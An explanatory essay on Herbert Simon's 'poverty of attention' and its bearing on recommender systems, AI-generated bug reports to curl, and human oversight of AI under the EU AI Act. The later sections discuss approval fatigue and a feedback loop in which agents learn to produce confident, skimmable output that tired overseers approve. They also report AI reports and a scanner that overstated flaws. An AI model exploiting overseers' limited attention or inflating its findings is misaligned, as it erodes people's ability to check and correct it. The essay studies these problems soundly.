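# Herbert Simon's poverty of attention and the limits of human oversight of AI

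## What did Herbert Simon mean by a poverty of attention?

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American social scientist who studied how people and organisations make decisions. He helped to found the field of artificial intelligence and won both the Turing Award (1975) and the Nobel prize in economics (1978). In 1971 he published a lecture, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, in Martin Greenberger's edited volume on computers and the public interest. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so people with plenty of information run short of attention. Attention here means the limited time and mental effort a person can give to taking in and judging information. Economists, business writers and critics of social media have since taken up the argument, and it now bears on whether people can oversee AI systems that produce more than anyone can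 read.

The lecture fits with Simon's best-known idea, "bounded rationality", because attention is one of the limits on what a person can find out. According to The Economist's *Economics of Attention* (2025), Simon wanted economists to replace the all-knowing optimiser with a person who "satisfices", or picks an option that is good enough given such limits.

Simon explained the scarcity of attention with a story about rabbits, reprinted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. His neighbours bought a pair for their daughter at Easter. One was male and the other female, and he soon lived in a rabbit-rich world. He wrote that whether a place is rich or poor in rabbits depends on how many there are relative to the lettuce and grass they can eat. A rabbit-rich world is therefore also a lettuce-poor one, and the lettuce has to go to some rabbits and not to others. In the analogy, the rabbits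 are information and the lettuce is attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Simon added, in a part that writers who quote this line often omit, that people then need to allocate their attention efficiently among all the sources that might consume it.

Poverty in this sense is a low ratio of attention to information. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, describes attention as decreasing while information increases, which is less precise than Simon's rabbit example, where the garden grows as much lettuce as before. If the number of documents on a manager's desk doubles, she still has eight working hours, but half as much time for each document. She doesn't have to read them all, and deciding to skip one takes only a moment, though with enough documents those moments add up.

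Simon then argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, in the form of attention. He liked to ask friends to work out what the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post* cost them with the reading time included. He reported that the result usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, and perhaps the benefits still outweighed the costs. The imbalance grows with the size of the audience. If someone spends an hour on a memo and sends it to 200 colleagues who each spend five minutes on it, the memo uses nearly seventeen hours of their time, none of which appears in the writer's own budget.

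An organisation that considers only how information is sent can therefore make matters worse while believing it has fixed them. Simon's example was a Foreign Office that thought it had a communications crisis. When a lot was happening in the world, its teletypes (slow machines that typed out incoming dispatches) fell behind, so the office replaced them with line printers with much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the recipients, including the Foreign Minister, would be "ready, willing, and able" to process the larger volume. The new printers moved the backlog from the machine room, where everyone could see it, to people's desks.

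Simon blamed such mistakes on habits that people formed when information was scarce. Americans grew up on the story of Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book and reading it by firelight, and Simon thought most of them could not bring themselves to throw away a bound volume. The habit may have served people well in the age of clay tablets and was at least tolerable in the age of print, but he considered it a handicap in a world of broadcasting and Xerox machines.

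### When a new system saves attention

Simon used the term "information-processing system" for anything that receives, transforms and sends information, such as a computer, a department or a person like the Foreign Minister. He said that adding a new one saves the rest of the organisation attention only if it takes in more of the information that others used to receive than it puts out, or in his shorter version, if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, a project-team coach's commentary on the lecture, notes that Simon italicised the sentence.

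In hours, the condition comes to a subtraction:

*attention saved = hours others used to spend on the material that the unit now absorbs − hours they now spend on what the unit produces*

Suppose a manager reads ten hours of field reports a week. Replacing them with a one-hour digest saves her nine hours. But if she gets a new two-hour weekly report that replaces nothing, her reading rises to twelve hours a week, however good the new report is.

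Simon counts only information that somebody used to receive. A monitoring system that condenses a million log entries into a page therefore saves attention only if somebody had been reading the entries. If nobody had, the organisation now has one more page to read. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for a good system, since a digest can meet it and still leave out the one field report that mattered. If the manager suspects this and spends four hours a week checking the originals, her saving drops from nine hours to five.

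Simon called a system that meets the condition an information condenser. He saw two ways for it to work. It can receive and store information that others would otherwise have to receive, as an archive does for people who look things up only when they need them. Or it can filter and transform its input into something that "demands fewer hours of attention than the input", as a digest does. Hours seem a better measure than the amount of information, since a page of dense figures can take longer to absorb than ten pages of plain narrative.

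Simon thought that designers should first decide how much information a system will keep away from everyone else. They usually begin with the information it will supply, which he considered "doing things backwards" in an information-rich world. He thought a management information system should aim to cut the time a manager spends receiving information, rather than bring her all the information she needs. *Information and Attention* applies this to project planners, who tend to write "engage senior leadership" into every plan. It advises them to work out the least attention the project requires from those leaders and ask for no more.

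Computers could add to the demand on people's attention or reduce it. They could flood people with output, as the line printers did, but Simon's condition applies to a computer as it does to a new department, and he hoped that machines would do much of the listening and thinking. Anthony Oettinger's summary, in the discussion printed with the lecture, was that information technology lets people put less effort into possessing and storing information and more into processing it. Caulfield finds Simon "far too trusting of technology" here, and thinks he was good on what systems should aim at but poor at predicting what they would do.

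In Adjacent Possible's *Condensing The Iceberg*, the writer Steven Johnson has since presented NotebookLM, a Google tool he works on, as the kind of condenser Simon described. A user gives it a pile of documents, and it picks out the most interesting parts, with citations that lead back to the full text. Johnson had found two versions of Simon's lecture, a typescript with handwritten edits and the final text. The tool listed the main differences in ten seconds, a task that would have taken him at least an hour.

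By Simon's arithmetic, though, Johnson probably didn't save any time. He says he probably would not have bothered with the edits otherwise, so the list added to his reading rather than replacing any of it. It may well have been worth the time even so.

### The replies of Deutsch and Shubik

The 1971 volume also prints replies by two other speakers. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, thought that attention involved much more than pointing the mind at something. As Caulfield lists the operations, a person who attends to a thing must:

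- recognise roughly what deserves notice, such as a stranger or something that does not fit;
- track it and keep attention on it;
- interpret it by asking what it resembles;
- decide on a response;
- carry the response out;
- learn from the result whether the response was right.

Interpretation and learning both depend on memory, and Deutsch worried that Simon was too eager to discard stored knowledge. Simon had wanted universities to drop much of what they taught. Deutsch replied that social scientists had once interpreted their findings in light of their knowledge of history, and that without enough of this knowledge, many of their abstractions might lose their meaning.

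Deutsch also wanted organisations to accept some redundancy, with several people or offices holding the same information and less of it passing through a single point at the top. This conflicts with Simon's condition. If two offices read the same dispatches and each writes a summary, the second office is waste by Simon's subtraction, but Deutsch saw it as insurance in case the first discards something important. Simon's account leaves out the harm done by wrongly discarding a message, and Deutsch seems to have the stronger argument wherever that harm is great. He was less convincing when he advised people to hold off acting while information is inconclusive. As an example, he said population growth was a more pressing issue than climate change because climate science was still murky.

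The economist Martin Shubik said that an optimum information system need not be the one that processes the most data. Full and detailed accounts do not protect the average stockholder, because it is easy to "swindle the unwary" by burying them in figures and footnotes that mean nothing to them. The senders in Simon's examples are careless at worst, but Shubik's sender knows that the reader is short of attention or expertise and profits from it. Disclosure may even help the swindler, who can truthfully say that everything was in the documents.

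Simon was less worried about people's ability to defend themselves. He said in the discussion that people had always lived among neighbours who told tall tales and fast talkers who could out-argue them, and had learned to wait until the next day, when they found the flaw in the argument. His father had taught him never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. The rule works because it gives people time to think. It is no use to someone who has to decide on the spot or who faces a new salesman every day.

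Simon's position had changed little a quarter of a century later. In *The future of information systems*, Simon (1997) wrote that improving an organisation meant conserving scarce human attention for the information most relevant to its decisions, rather than making more information available. To do this, he wanted to draw on artificial intelligence, operations research (the mathematical study of planning and logistics), and what cognitive psychologists had learned over forty years about how much information people can handle. His use of psychology brings him somewhat closer to Deutsch, since a designer who wants to save attention needs to know what it consists of.

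### Attention as something to win and sell

Simon never used the phrase "attention economy" in the lecture, as Johnson points out, though many people credit him with the idea. The writers who made the phrase popular cared instead about how to get attention.

*The Attention Economy*, Goldhaber's 1997 article in the online journal *First Monday*, starts from the premise that scarcity governs economies. Information on the internet was abundant, so he reasoned that there could be no "information economy". Attention was scarce, and it flowed in the opposite direction from information, from audiences to performers. He treated attention as a form of wealth that accumulates like property, because a star who has held an audience once can hold it again more easily. This wealth is located in the minds of the audience. Someone who lives off attention should therefore welcome copying, which brings in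 more of it, and Goldhaber read the fights over copyright as a clash between the old economy and the new. He expected money to follow attention, but he did not think money could reliably buy it. As an example, he told his audience that no fee could make a roomful of people listen closely to a reading of the phone book.

Goldhaber was right that attention is scarce, but he also predicted that money would lose its importance as attention took over, and that the desire for monetary reward would fade. This has not happened. In *The Economics of Attention*, a broad survey of the field, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) observe that many of the most profitable businesses, including internet search and social media, make their money by attracting people's attention and redirecting it. Attention has become a commodity that firms buy, sell and even "steal", a word for which they cite the legal scholar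 Tim Wu, among others. Wu's *The Attention Merchants* (2016) is a history of businesses that gather an audience with free or cheap entertainment and resell it to advertisers.

Business writers applied the idea to companies. In *The Attention Economy*, Davenport and Beck (2001) warned that companies would fall hopelessly behind unless they learned to capture, manage and keep attention, both among their own staff and in the market. Their advice on overloaded staff is close to Simon's, but their advice on the market is about taking up as much of other people's attention as possible. They saw no need to separate the two kinds of advice.

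The economist Josef Falkinger did separate them. Simon had asked how people can allocate their attention efficiently among sources of information, whereas Falkinger, in *Attention Economies* (2003), asked which sources survive when they compete for it. In his model each sender, such as a firm, a news agency or a political party, has a fixed range, the largest audience it can reach, and chooses how strong a signal to send at a cost. Its impact rises with the strength of the signal and the attentiveness of its audience, which depends on the total volume of signals reaching that audience. Each sender is tiny compared with the whole, so it takes the audience's attentiveness as given and has no reason to send a weaker signal for the audience's sake.

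Falkinger's main result is that when technology gives senders a longer range, fewer of them may survive even though each person hears from more of them than before. If ten towns had three local newspapers each, and eight papers with worldwide reach drove them all out, every reader would have eight papers to choose from instead of three, but the total number of papers would fall from thirty to eight. Falkinger also notes that an idea everyone would have valued can disappear in this competition because stronger signals kept people from noticing it.

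For Simon, attention was a scarce resource, and a good system used as little of it as possible. A business that sells attention, by contrast, succeeds by taking more of it. A digest that cuts a manager's reading from ten hours to one is a success by Simon's standard, but a firm that sold advertisements alongside that reading would count it as a failure. Companies that run recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees next, choose between these standards whenever they decide what to measure.

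### Rational inattention

Another group of economists stayed on the receiver's side. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), Christopher Sims modelled a person who could in principle learn anything but can process only so much, and who therefore chooses what to notice. Let *x* be the state of the world, *s* the signal about it that she chooses to take in, *a* the action she then picks, and *u* her payoff. Her problem is to

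*maximise E[u(a, x)] subject to I(x; s) ≤ κ, where I(x; s) = H(x) − H(x | s)*

*H(x)* is the entropy of *x*, a measure of her uncertainty in bits, and *H(x | s)* is her average remaining uncertainty once she has the signal. The difference, *I(x; s)*, is how much she learns from the signal, and κ is the most she can process. Some later versions drop the fixed limit and instead subtract a penalty from her payoff for each bit she processes.

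Suppose someone with limited attention has to estimate two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, and her loss on each is the square of her error. One quantity is volatile, with a variance of 16, and the other is quiet, with a variance of 1. One bit of information about a quantity cuts its variance to a quarter. If she has one bit and uses it all on the volatile quantity, her expected loss is 4 + 1 = 5. If she splits it evenly, each variance halves and her expected loss is 8 + 0.5 = 8.5. She therefore ignores the quiet quantity until she has more than two bits, because it takes two bits to reduce the volatile one's variance to 1. Stakes matter as much as volatility. If the loss from errors about the quiet quantity were twenty times as large, she would turn to it first.

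The theory therefore predicts that people attend to what is both uncertain and important to get right, and ignore anything below some threshold. Economists have used this to explain why households and investors react slowly and only partially to economic news. On this account, they sensibly give such news only part of their limited attention.

Simon would have recognised the limit in Sims's model, but perhaps not the agent who faces it. She is still an optimiser, because she chooses the best way to divide her limited attention. To do that, she must already know how variable everything is and how much harm each mistake would do, which Simon's satisficer does not know. The model also leaves out part of what Simon meant by a poverty of attention. Sims's agent uses attention only on the information she processes, so having more information available can never leave her worse off. In practice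 it can, as anyone who has sorted a full inbox knows. Falkinger points out in a footnote that even trash absorbs attention before you can scrap it.

The experiments that Loewenstein and Wojtowicz review give the model some support. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had people work on two tasks at once and paid them for each, but only if they did the main one perfectly. They gave the main task all the attention it needed and the other whatever was left, adjusting second by second, much as an optimiser would.

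Other results fit less well. In a 1957 study, listeners who heard two different passages at once, one in each ear, could follow only one, yet they had little trouble with a single passage played at double speed. The words arrived at about the same rate both times, so neither a limit on bits per second nor a count of hours like Simon's can explain the difference. The number of separate streams overwhelmed the listeners. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz conclude that attention is subject to a series of limits at different stages of processing, although they think economists can often treat it as a single resource without much harm. They also stress that much of attention is involuntary, since some stimuli capture it automatically and boredom and curiosity redirect it.

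The survey covers technologies that seek attention and technologies, such as machine learning, that may complement or replace it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of the Attention Economy* (2025) remarks on how much of the economic research concerns consumers and what they are willing to buy and pay. Simon's lecture, by contrast, was about managers, officials and a minister with too many dispatches to read.

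## How does the argument apply to recommender systems and machine-written content?

A social media feed picks a few dozen posts for each user from the thousands it could show her, which is roughly the work that Simon wanted machines to do. Most large platforms rank posts by expected engagement, a collective term for actions such as clicking, replying or watching a video to the end. The software predicts how likely the user is to take each action, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results:

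*score = weight of a click × P(click) + weight of a reply × P(reply) + …*

Suppose a reply counts five times as much as a click. A post with a click probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.05 scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35. Another post, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.01, scores 0.25 and appears lower, even if the user would rather see it. An infuriating post can rank higher this way because people reply to things they dislike.

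Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Simon would have counted those two minutes as time taken from the reader, but they raised the tweet's score in the feed.

A ranked feed can save attention or use more of it. Suppose a user needs forty minutes to scroll through everything posted by the accounts she follows. If the feed puts the best posts at the top and she stops after ten minutes, it saves her half an hour. If it adds posts from strangers and keeps her scrolling for an hour, she spends an extra twenty minutes, however good the posts are. Twitter's internal tests, cited by Milli and colleagues, found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking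 than with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. The extra time doesn't prove harm, since people also spend longer on things they enjoy.

Some critics of this business, such as Tim Wu in his history of the trade in audiences, share Simon's concern without starting from his argument. James Williams, who used to work at Google, starts from Simon. In *The Age of Attention*, Williams (2018) quotes the passage on the poverty of attention, including the part about allocation that others leave out. But he thinks the main risk is that people will lose control of their attention, rather than that information will use it up "as though it were some finite, quantifiable resource". He compares this to the video game Tetris, where an endless supply of blocks does no harm until they fall too fast to steer.

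The point about speed is closer to Simon's view than Williams suggests, because blocks per minute is also a ratio of information to time. The point about control is new. Simon's measure counts only time, so it gives the same result for two people who each spend an hour on a feed, even if one decided to and the other couldn't put her phone down.

### When clicks and considered preferences differ

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) modelled this loss of control mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They start with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host may conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though she hopes he will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, he would probably be right to refill it.

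Their user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's preferences count as what she really wants. The platform means well, but it sees only how long she stays. While she is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average, and it costs her *W*, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she has had enough, her impulsive self carries her on to one more item with probability *p* each time. The expected number of items she consumes, *T*, and her expected net gain, *S*, are

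*T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

In both formulas the first term covers the items she wanted. The second covers the ones she consumed on impulse, which give her nothing and cost her *W* each. She can foresee all this, and she stays away if *S* would be negative. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the results are:

| Chance of one more item on impulse (*p*) | Items per visit (*T*) | Net gain (*S*) |
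| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| anything higher | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If a platform can change only *p*, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no gain. The company would see its figures improve steadily until she suddenly quit.

But a visit of ten items can also be good for her. If *p* stays at zero and better content raises *q* to 0.9, she again consumes ten items, and her net gain is 10. The company can't tell from session length alone which of the two has happened. Sometimes more compulsive content is also more enjoyable. If *v* rises by 0.8*p* in the example, her gain peaks at 6 when *p* is 0.5, but engagement keeps growing until she consumes about 13.6 items and gains nothing.

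The platform in the model is already trying to make its users happy, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on the user's behalf, but learned only from her clicks, would fail in the same way. The model also optimistically assumes that the user knows her own weakness. Someone who underestimated *p* could keep coming back even though the platform made her worse off.

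Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, shuffled them, and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied), but among political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

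This is fairly mild evidence against engagement ranking. On the whole it chose slightly better tweets than no ranking, and the gap between clicks and stated wishes appeared in politics. Ranking by stated wishes also has problems. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them from the engagement ranking, so a platform choosing from all its tweets might do better.

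### The costs of an unranked feed

Engagement, then, carries some information about value. Defenders of ranking can also argue that a chronological feed leaves the sorting to the user. Suppose she follows a friend who posts once a week and a newspaper that posts forty times a day. She has to scroll past about 280 newspaper posts to find the one from her friend. Showing the newest posts first gives the most space to whoever posts most, which is not the efficient allocation of attention that Simon wanted.

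A chronological feed also doesn't fully return control to the user. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them finished. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no significant effect on opinions. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. The algorithm therefore partly shapes the list of accounts a user follows, even though that list looks like a record of the user's own choices. This also makes the comparison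 in the Twitter audit harder to interpret, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment found no effect on affective polarization, which is hostility between supporters of opposing parties. An earlier study that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election also found no effect. Stanford University (2025) reports that researchers there consider chronological ranking a rather blunt instrument. Their own experiment instead changed which posts the algorithm favoured.

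*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes that experiment, which used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days of normal use, the extension moved flagged posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. In total, 1,256 participants completed the ten-day experiment.

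Those who saw fewer flagged posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are rough (the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), and the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended. Changing how many flagged posts people saw had no measurable effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

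In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a later, larger trial. For six months around the same election, they randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to keep their usual feeds or get one of five new rankings, all of which used AI classifiers to find constructive posts. One ranking replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, and another added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Users reported slightly fewer good experiences, and their well-being and knowledge of the news did not change.

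This is encouraging for a platform, because it could make its feed a little less divisive without losing much of its audience's time. It is less encouraging for anyone who hoped to get that time back, since users spent about as long on the new feeds as on the old ones. Neither team had set out to save attention. Testing Simon's idea would require a ranking that tried to show people what they wanted in fewer minutes.

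### When writing costs less than reading

Generative AI reduces the time it takes to write a message. The memo in the earlier example took an hour to write, and its 200 recipients spent nearly seventeen hours in total reading it. If a language model drafts the memo in a minute, the reading takes as long as before, and the writer has less reason to consider whether it is worth sending.

The maintainers of curl have dealt with a severe version of this. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. A small team maintains it, and anyone can report a security flaw to them. Until early 2026 the project paid rewards for reports of real flaws. AI made it easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that didn't exist, and in July 2025 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained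 in *Death by a thousand slops* that such reports were exhausting the team.

The curl team received nine bug reports in the last full week of December and confirmed one. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 27 December 2025 that AI had made almost all of them longer than necessary. One ran to 736 lines, and some took a lot of time to debunk. The next month, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

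The team tried several defences, which Stenberg described in a talk covered by the news site LWN. A form requiring people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project then stopped paying rewards, so that a false report could no longer earn money.

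The false reports largely stopped that spring, but the maintainers' workload grew. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and that almost all of them involved AI. The curl team was confirming 15 to 16 per cent as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and many of the others described real bugs. Developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. By late May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

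The better reports can take more work than the bad ones, because a maintainer can close a false report after checking the claim. If the claim is true, the maintainer also has to assess how serious the flaw is, write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and discuss all this with the reporter. According to his weekly email of 5 June 2026, Stenberg spent almost all his days on this work and apologised for neglecting other proposed changes to curl.

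Many people told him to ignore anything AI had produced. He replied, in posts collected with Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that ignoring a real flaw because a machine had found it would leave users vulnerable. Simon's advice to keep more information out is easiest to follow when most of the information is worthless. Here the maintainers had reason to want nearly all of it but didn't have enough time to deal with it.

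The curl team rationed its attention anyway, accepting no vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users but conceded that it was too early to be sure. In September someone reported one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it. If the reporter had found the flaw in July, the report would probably have had to wait until August. Since late October the team has also asked people to report minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them. This spreads the work without reducing the total, and it lets attackers see those flaws earlier.

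The high volume of reports may not last. A developer of the software HAProxy, commenting on Stenberg's April post, thought the new tools were clearing a long backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports afterwards. In the autumn, Stenberg saw no sign of a decline coming, at least in the next several months.

### Letting machines do the reading

AI can also do some of the reading for people, as Simon hoped. The language models in the feed experiments read every post, and Piccardi and colleagues report that their model's labels agreed with those of trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions another system that lets users re-rank their own feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Users of that system state directly what they want more of, which addresses the problem with a plug-in that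 learns only from clicks.

One drawback is that people may not notice what a filter has removed. In the X experiment, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience, even though the extension moved an average of 85 posts per person per day down the feed in the group that saw less hostility. This helped the experiment, but in everyday use it would give people little chance to catch a filter's mistakes. Participants could at least still find the demoted posts by scrolling far enough.

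In the autumn, curl tried a different kind of AI reader when it joined OSS Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that searches the code of important free software for security flaws. On 5 November the scanner sent the team a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg thinks that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately, so the one email may have saved attention overall by replacing a larger number of reports.

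The maintainers still had to judge every item. They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. For the last item, the suggested patch would have created the flaw it was supposed to fix. The team had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low count. Even so, the scanner's labels overstated the seriousness of all but four of the findings, in the team's judgment, so the maintainers could not simply rely on them. Nor could they ignore the email, because it reported 41 real problems.

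AI has made reports easier to judge in one way: many now include a short program that triggers the flaw, so a maintainer can run it instead of following a long argument. But Stenberg says the explanations are convoluted and repetitive, and he asks reporters to begin by describing the problem in a few sentences of their own. This shifts some of the work back to the reporter, who should already understand the flaw. It also works as a check, because a reporter who can't write that description probably isn't ready to send the report.

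A maintainer could instead have a language model summarise each report. A summary can cut repetition without losing anything, but it can also drop the details that determine how much a flaw matters. The serious flaw that reached curl in September could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, which sounds like an emergency when described in one sentence. But an attacker could exploit it only if the victim uploaded a file of about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, the attacker knew how curl had been built for that machine, and memory was allocated in a particular sequence that varies from system to system. Because of these conditions, the team rated the flaw high rather than critical. A summary that left them out would have been quicker to read but would have supported the wrong rating.

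## Can people pay enough attention to oversee AI systems, as the law requires?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which means people monitor the system, judge what it does, and stop or override it when needed. Curl's maintainers could stop accepting reports for a month when they ran out of time, but an official who has to check an AI system's recommendations on asylum claims may not have that option.

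### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

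- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and alert the authorities.

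Article 14 also bars deployers of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Deutsch defended this kind of redundancy against Simon. If each reviewer independently misses one false match in five, both will miss only one in 25, though the benefit shrinks if they trust the same misleading score. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a lot of harm.

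Neither article limits an overseer's workload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A caseworker who spends an eight-hour day checking an AI system's recommendations has twelve minutes per case if there are 40 cases, and 72 seconds if there are 400. A regulator could argue that 72 seconds is too short for "effective" oversight, or that "necessary support" includes enough time. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, which could address workload.

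None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

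### The case that people cannot do it

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does. That wording brings a person into the process but doesn't specify how closely they must examine the decision.

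Green concludes from research on people working with algorithms that they cannot reliably do what these policies expect. He thinks the policies also do harm. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that someone will check it, and when it goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, who is often fairly junior.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. It could not use an algorithm that violated rights or was untrustworthy, even if a person checked the output. This seems to be a good use of attention, because one careful review comes before thousands of hurried ones. But people would still have to read the justification,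 and an agency could bury a weak case in a long report, as Shubik's swindlers did with their accounts.

The AI Act at least acknowledges that overseers are fallible. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. But they point out that the provider must make overseers aware of the bias, while the bias arises at the deployer, where organisation and motivation contribute to it. The duty is also hard to enforce, because to show that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator needs to know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Making the caseworker with 72 seconds per case aware of the bias probably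 won't help much on its own.

Green's examples are mostly algorithms that produce one score or recommendation at a time. An AI agent instead carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this makes oversight much harder, and they summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". The overseer is usually also the user, who is trying to get her own work done while following the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and changes of plan. When the agent keeps asking for permission, she develops approval fatigue, which means that people become less careful when they have to approve many actions in a row.

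They trace the longer-term part of the problem to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to step in when it fails, but the routine work was what kept them in practice. An operator who adjusts a furnace by hand fifty times a day knows how it responds. If an automatic controller takes over and she steps in only when there is an emergency a year later, she has to handle the hardest case after a year without practice. Better automation makes this worse, because she gets even less practice and the failures left to her are rarer and stranger.

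Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, agents will learn to produce more of it, which makes careful checking even less likely.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of their evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The evidence that people approve things too readily is more direct.

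### An experiment with a dangerous command

Most of this evidence comes from programming, which the Act does not list as a high-risk use, but it tests the same assumption about what overseers can do. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve individual actions. In August the company announced that an automated check would take over most of these approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for this change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers.

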